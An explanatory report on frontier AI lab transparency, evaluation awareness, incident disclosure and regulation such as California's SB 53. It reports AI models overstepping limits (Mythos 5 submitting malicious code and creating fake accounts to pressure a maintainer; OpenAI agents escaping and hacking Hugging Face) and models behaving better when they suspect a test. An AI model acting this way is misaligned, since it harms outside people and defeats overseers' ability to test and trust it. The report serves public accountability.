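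The companies were best at disclosing information that helps them sell a product or protect themselves legally, such as terms of use and lists of banned uses. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers couldn't tell how much of a good score came from memory.

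The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. The nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

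Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4, after publishing a detailed paper on Llama 3 the year before.

The index is also the best available test of whether companies that release weights are more transparent in general. The five that had released the weights of their main model scored an average of 50, compared with about 35 for the eight that hadn't. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for this lead, with an average of about 81. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were among the most influential open developers of 2025, but they averaged about 30 and all finished in the bottom half. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed one 37. So a company that releases weights isn't necessarily candid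 about its tests or its data.

The index measures how much a company discloses, whatever the disclosed facts are, so a high score doesn't mean the company is safe. IBM scored 95 for a family of fairly small models, one of which it says cost about $10 million to build. A journal published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, but the paper covers the same edition of the index, and no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December.

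### How other graders rate the labs

Other organisations grade labs on how well they manage danger, as well as how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its AI Safety Index twice in 2025. Anthropic got a C+ in both July and December. OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C- to C, while Meta and xAI stayed in the D range. No company got higher than a D in either edition for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. SaferAI, which rates labs' risk management, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% in July 2025.

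Anthropic came first among these five labs in all of these gradings and in the transparency index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the graders rely heavily on the same public documents. A lab that writes a detailed framework does well with all of them, whether or not its staff follow it. The rankings of the other four labs vary more. SaferAI put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Meta well below.

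In 2026 METR tried an approach that depends less on what a lab publishes. It assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using what it called "much more internal information" than it had when it tested Mythos 5.2. This kind of assessment can show whether a lab does what its documents say. But it requires the lab's consent and a lot of work, and it covers only one question at one company, so it can't yet replace the cruder gradings.

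### Late cards and rewritten promises

Labs have often failed to meet their own standards for publication. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and other companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Google was later so slow to publish its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked whether it had broken its public commitments.

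OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. In May, xAI missed the deadline it had set for finishing its safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

By the time a lab publishes a late card, customers have already started to build on the model. If the tests revealed something alarming, outsiders learn of it when millions of people are using the product. Still, the lab did eventually publish in two of these three cases. Public commitments gave critics something specific to complain about, and that seems to have done some good.

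Labs can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the decision. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main dangers.

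Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it could ensure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a narrower commitment to delay under certain conditions. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a safety promise matters most when keeping it would mean falling behind them.

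Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed further changes to the framework, including changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons, and to its rules on redaction and review. An updated threshold may be stricter, looser or just clearer, and outsiders have to compare the old and new wording to find out. Listing the changes makes this much easier, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse them. OpenAI has promised to do something similar by explaining changes to its principles.

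Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading labs, and all five finished in the middle of the index. The researchers think these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, which may explain why the pressure to disclose is weak. Business customers seem to exert more pressure than the public does. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have reason to ask questions. Laws in California and the European Union now require some safety publications, which makes those harder to drop.

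### When disclosure led to a change

Disclosure has sometimes led a company to change its conduct quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, disclosed that the model would give less effective help to people trying to build leading language models, for example with the systems used to train them. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up competitors who were willing to break its terms. Less than an hour after someone posted the *System Card* on the forum Hacker News, a reader quoted its statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

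A programmer who got a poor answer would therefore not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had caused it deliberately. On 11 June Anthropic (2026) added a list of corrections to the card, saying it had changed how these safeguards behaved and rewritten the description. The timing suggests that criticism contributed to the change, although Anthropic may already have been planning it. Users could hardly have objected to a hidden safeguard if the card had not disclosed it.

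Published instructions also made it much easier to find the likely cause of a failure at xAI. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI had put Grok's standing instructions online a couple of months earlier. This didn't prevent the posts, but it let outsiders see that xAI had told Grok, in a recent version, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted that instruction.

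The fullest public record of an incident concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

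AISI published an incident report on 4 August, and AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests and has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its test systems. Anthropic raised its risk estimate to "low" in August because of such incidents. It still released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the incidents changed its stated confidence more visibly than its plans. Such ratings would be more useful to outsiders if labs also announced in advance which rating would stop a release.

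### Tests that the model recognises

Even an honest lab can publish misleading results if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The problem has grown quickly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

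In its published constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. If it does, the suspicion doesn't matter much. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic tried to find out whether the model behaves this way. Investigators reviewed records of its tests with tools that read a model's internal activity, and an automated judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of a test seemed to affect a real choice. The score was high enough to count as a clear connection in 43% of the records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

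That figure is uncomfortable to publish, but a reader can't do much with it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), points out that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Without one, nobody can work out how far to discount the card's other results.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, so the exact numbers mean little. But a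 lab that ran only obvious tests could have reported a large improvement in honesty that came partly from the model recognising the tests.

A system card can also overstate how dangerous a model is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. Models that guess the purpose wrongly may therefore behave worse in tests than in practice. The study comes from OpenAI, which would benefit if people took bad test results less seriously, although it has also said that it will keep tracking the gap.

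AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think nothing is real. The researchers recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

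This advice seems right, and it means that bad results are more informative than good ones. If a model attacks someone in a test, it will do so under at least some conditions, even if the test exaggerates how often, whereas a model that behaves well may just have recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better after the incident because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

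### Why labs withhold, and what candour can hide

Labs have several reasons for withholding facts, some better than others. Describing training data invites copyright claims, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Details of computing power may help competitors. Wan and colleagues add that publishing risks could make a company more liable if someone is later harmed. One company that declined to join the index argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses. That is hard to believe, because such firms took the top three places.

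The researchers conclude that each company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures, since IBM disclosed everything they asked about data and computing while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none of it. But IBM's model was cheap by industry standards, and the developers of the models that probably used the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used. A leading lab could disclose far more than most do now, but it would probably have more to lose than IBM did.

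Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An exact description of how a filter works, or of the prompts that got past it, could help an attacker more than it helps the public, so Anthropic redacts its public risk reports. More general facts are less dangerous. A criminal may learn from the Opus 5.5 card which Claude model refuses least, but could find that out in an afternoon anyway, while a business that reads the card knows to add its own protections. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they guard their weights against theft. Both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe these protections in this much detail with little or no loss of security.

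Selective disclosure is harder to deal with. A lab that publishes embarrassing results looks honest, and readers may then trust it on subjects where it has published nothing. That trust may be misplaced even if the results are real, because a story about strange behaviour in a contrived test harms a lab much less than evidence that managers overruled the safety team. Labs that disclose little can also look better than they deserve. Critics can find plenty to quote in the Opus 5.5 card, while a company that never ran the tests has no bad results to explain. If journalists and customers punish labs only for the bad results they can see, labs will learn to publish fewer of them.

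Readers can trust a lab's account more when someone else holds the same records. Anthropic couldn't easily have played down what Mythos 5 did in July, because AISI had run the test, kept the logs and was about to publish its own findings. When a model misbehaves inside a lab, usually only the lab has the records.

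## What do regulators see that the public does not?

A public authority can get records that journalists and customers can't, because it can promise to keep them secret and it can order a lab to hand them over.

Secrecy helps because attackers or competitors could use some of the facts officials most need, such as the exact prompts that get past a lab's filters or the design of an unreleased model. Labs have resisted having to publish commercially valuable facts. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers reveal what data they trained on, arguing that its datasets were valuable because they weren't public. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Filing the information confidentially avoids most of that objection.

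The power to compel answers matters because a lab can ignore a request or answer it vaguely. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. Even the subpoena took time to produce results, and in November Bonta said that OpenAI had still not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

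### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the best example of a law that uses both public and confidential disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

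California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

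Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

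| What the developer discloses | Who receives it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework (large developers) | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
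| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours of discovery |

In the framework, a large developer must describe its thresholds and safeguards, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also follow the framework, which makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. But the developer still writes those promises and can weaken them, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

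The transparency report can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement.

A developer may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible because an investigator can later check whether a redaction labelled "security" was really made for that reason.

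The confidential summaries cover the risks of models used inside the lab, which the public documents often miss. A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the model could still escape its controls or help an employee do something dangerous. California's Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries, incident reports or whistleblowers' reports.

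SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking these rules, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and is hardly noticeable for OpenAI or Google. Any real deterrent therefore comes from publicity and having to answer questions in court.

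California has no routine way to find violations of SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law gives the office that receives a lab's quarterly summary no power to enter the lab and compare the summary with the original test results.

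### Who can blow the whistle

This makes employees an important source of information for regulators. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the developer is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to deal with the problem. The developer can't punish employees for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

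A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets a monthly update, and the company's directors see the reports at least quarterly, except for any director accused in one.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who sees managers hiding a failed test probably isn't covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this narrow definition to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little strong, because an older state law still protects other employees who report violations, though it is less useful for a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press, so a warning that officials ignore may never become public.

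### The first year

The attack on Hugging Face showed that the threshold for reporting incidents was too high. OpenAI was testing experimental models when some 700 of its agents compromised its own systems and then hacked Hugging Face, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026). California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

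SB 53 requires labs to tell the state about four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The second and third are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, which count only if someone is killed or injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lab can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents while they hack another company and have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

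OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and it defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

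This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the warning signs before it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, over several weeks, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. An agent that uses someone's computers without permission but reads nothing confidential might fall outside OpenAI's definition. A regulator would most like to hear about such incidents, because there is still time to prevent a worse one.

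California filed that complaint on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Holtzclaw reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI works. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

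A more direct accusation under SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group claims that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released its Astra models without doing so. If that's right, the omission may be a violation because OpenAI made the promise in its framework. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December.

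The public does not know how many confidential reports California has received. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports, and the attorney general must do so for whistleblowers' reports. Few companies are large enough to have the main duties, so the summaries may contain little information once everything that could identify a company is removed.

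### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's approach has spread. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws of New York and Illinois and finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls this the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

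New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

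Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law gives large developers new duties to report risks, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). More importantly, it requires an independent third party to audit their safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* when the bill passed. The audit fills the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53, because an outsider will regularly compare what the developer promised with what it did.

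| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Attorney general, after a tip or suspicion |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | New state office |
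| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, yearly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission's AI Office |

The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents ready for the AI Office and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

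The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to comply by some other means. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but publish only summaries, where those are needed. They have between two and 15 days to first report a serious incident, depending on its type. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like July's fits that category much better than it fits SB 53, although it's less clear how far the EU's rules apply to an experimental model that nobody in Europe can use.

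The AI Office began using its powers quickly. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright. Companies can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Since August, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

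### Testing before release

A regulator that reads a lab's reports sees what the lab has already found. AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, run their own tests. They are technical offices within government departments, not regulators. Labs let them test closed models by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release.

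Government testers can get much more access than customers do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models without trained refusals, unpublished details of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could attack the others separately. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two flaws in it. Together, they could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Confidentiality worked well here because publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have put users at risk.

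What the institutes may publish about a closed model is less clear, because the labs and governments have not released most of their agreements in full. In 2024, AISI said it would publish selected results but withhold proprietary material and anything sensitive for national security. It also said it would keep its methods secret so that developers couldn't prepare for particular tests. Its findings appear in its own reports or as summaries in the labs' system cards. Both institutes can be much franker about open models, as their reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show.

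Neither institute can stop a release, but testers who find something alarming can tell the lab and warn their own government. The lab can also decide when to give them the model. Google told *Time* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. Testing after release can still lead to fixes, but it can't influence the decision to release.

### Plans for mandatory testing in the United States

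No federal law requires American labs to submit models for testing before release. President Trump has asked the industry to police itself, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found in October 2026 that investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that companies had begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework Trump had laid out, while the Federal Trade Commission appeared to be expanding an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The federal government can therefore still demand answers after something goes wrong.

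Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so the penalty for an unresolved violation could exceed SB 53's maximum after five days.

California has more detailed plans. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework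 is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Most of this would need new legislation, and a federal law could override it.

Amodei wants Congress to act, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

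A lab can leave an awkward experiment out of a quarterly summary much more easily than it can hide it from evaluators working on site. Those evaluators could see which models exist, watch tests as they happen, and ask staff why a result in the draft is missing from the final report. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where US inspectors work permanently at every operating plant.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants to require, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing, and its staff would probably help define the tests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) stresses that Amodei is asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company, and reports that people outside Anthropic received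 the plan coolly.

The charge fits the waiting period less well than some other parts of the plan, because the wait would mostly slow whichever lab had the strongest model, often Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, though companies can share an interest in rules that keep newcomers out. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Sacks's worry but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. His response seems better because, if labs might capture the evaluators, Congress can stop labs from choosing or paying them, whereas having no evaluators leaves the labs to judge themselves.

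### What can go wrong with a confidential regulator

Officials may not understand what they receive. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) found that lawmakers who want mandatory audits were still learning what evaluators do and what the pitfalls are. Governments also compete with labs for the few people who can evaluate AI systems. California is turning to outside experts. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. The state still needs enough expertise of its own, however, to recognise a bad audit.

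Using outside experts also makes capture more likely, because an auditor who wants a lab's business next year has a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 therefore sets standards for auditors' independence. Job moves are harder to regulate. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. They finished the work before moving, and nothing suggests that it was biased. But the field is so small that regulators often oversee former colleagues or possible employers. Governments commonly make officials wait before joining a company they oversaw, and the US nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant.

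Secrets can leak from governments too. In January 2024 hackers broke into a US government system that held security plans for chemical plants, though investigators found no evidence that they copied any. An archive of labs' worst incidents would attract hackers at least as much. SB 53 reduces the danger by asking labs for summaries and restricting who can read them. Officials can also inspect the most sensitive material on the lab's own machines and take away only their conclusions. Both precautions make it harder for a second official to check the first one's judgement.

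The public can't easily tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If California's emergency office received a clear warning and did nothing, its anonymised yearly report might not reveal the failure. SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to the Legislature, which gives elected politicians some chance to check. A better remedy would be to publish each report once the danger has passed, as security researchers do with software flaws. AISI's public reports on its July hacking exercise gave attackers little help, which shows that this can work.

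Finally, officials can use their power over labs for purposes unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer-protection law, the same general kind of power that Bonta is using in response to a real cyberattack. The usual remedy is a law that states what officials may ask for and why, and lets labs challenge demands in court. Governments can also keep testing separate from punishment, as Britain does with AISI. A lab has less to fear from testers who can't fine it or block its products, but those testers see only what the lab agrees to show them.

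## Who outside a lab has a say in its decisions?

Regulators can question a lab and sometimes punish it, but they rarely take part in its decisions. Open governance would let outsiders take part, though people use the phrase for three different things. A lab may publish its rules so that outsiders know how it decides. It may consult outsiders, asking for their views while staying free to ignore them. Or outsiders may hold power, such as a right to choose directors or veto a release.

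The difference between informing outsiders, consulting them and giving them power matters most when they disagree with management. Those who know the lab's rules can point out that it broke them, and those who gave advice can complain that it didn't listen, but only those with a veto can stop a release.

### OpenAI's board and the crisis of 2023

As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shareholders, and its board chose its own members. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors were allowed to own a stake in it. OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before their returns.

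On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave almost no details.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to lose money, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed it too. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board.

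No court or investor had overruled the directors. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to dismiss him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. So the board did have legal power over OpenAI, but the staff and Microsoft could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

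The outside directors also lacked information and allies. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Because the directors explained so little, employees had no reason to take their side. The outcome means that a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker than it looks if the staff won't accept its use. Some people regard that outcome as a healthy check on four people who handled a major decision badly, and they may be right.

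### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit. Delaware News (2025) notes that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity". After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed a revised restructuring on 28 October.

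OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides its shareholders'. The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out that the company's board decides how to weigh them. The change also removed the limit on investors' profits. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), valued that stake at about $130 billion.

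The Foundation controls the company through its "Class N" shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors. A quarter of the ordinary shares wouldn't give it that control.

California's attorney general, Bonta, said he had won concessions from OpenAI to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The detailed conditions, which matter most for outside influence, are in his office's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

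| Condition | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | In the company's certificate of incorporation; critics doubt that directors follow it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
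| Besides the committee's chair, one more director will sit only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No sign of staff who work on overseeing the company |
| Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | Nothing about what happens at the meetings |
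| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | No report seems to have appeared |

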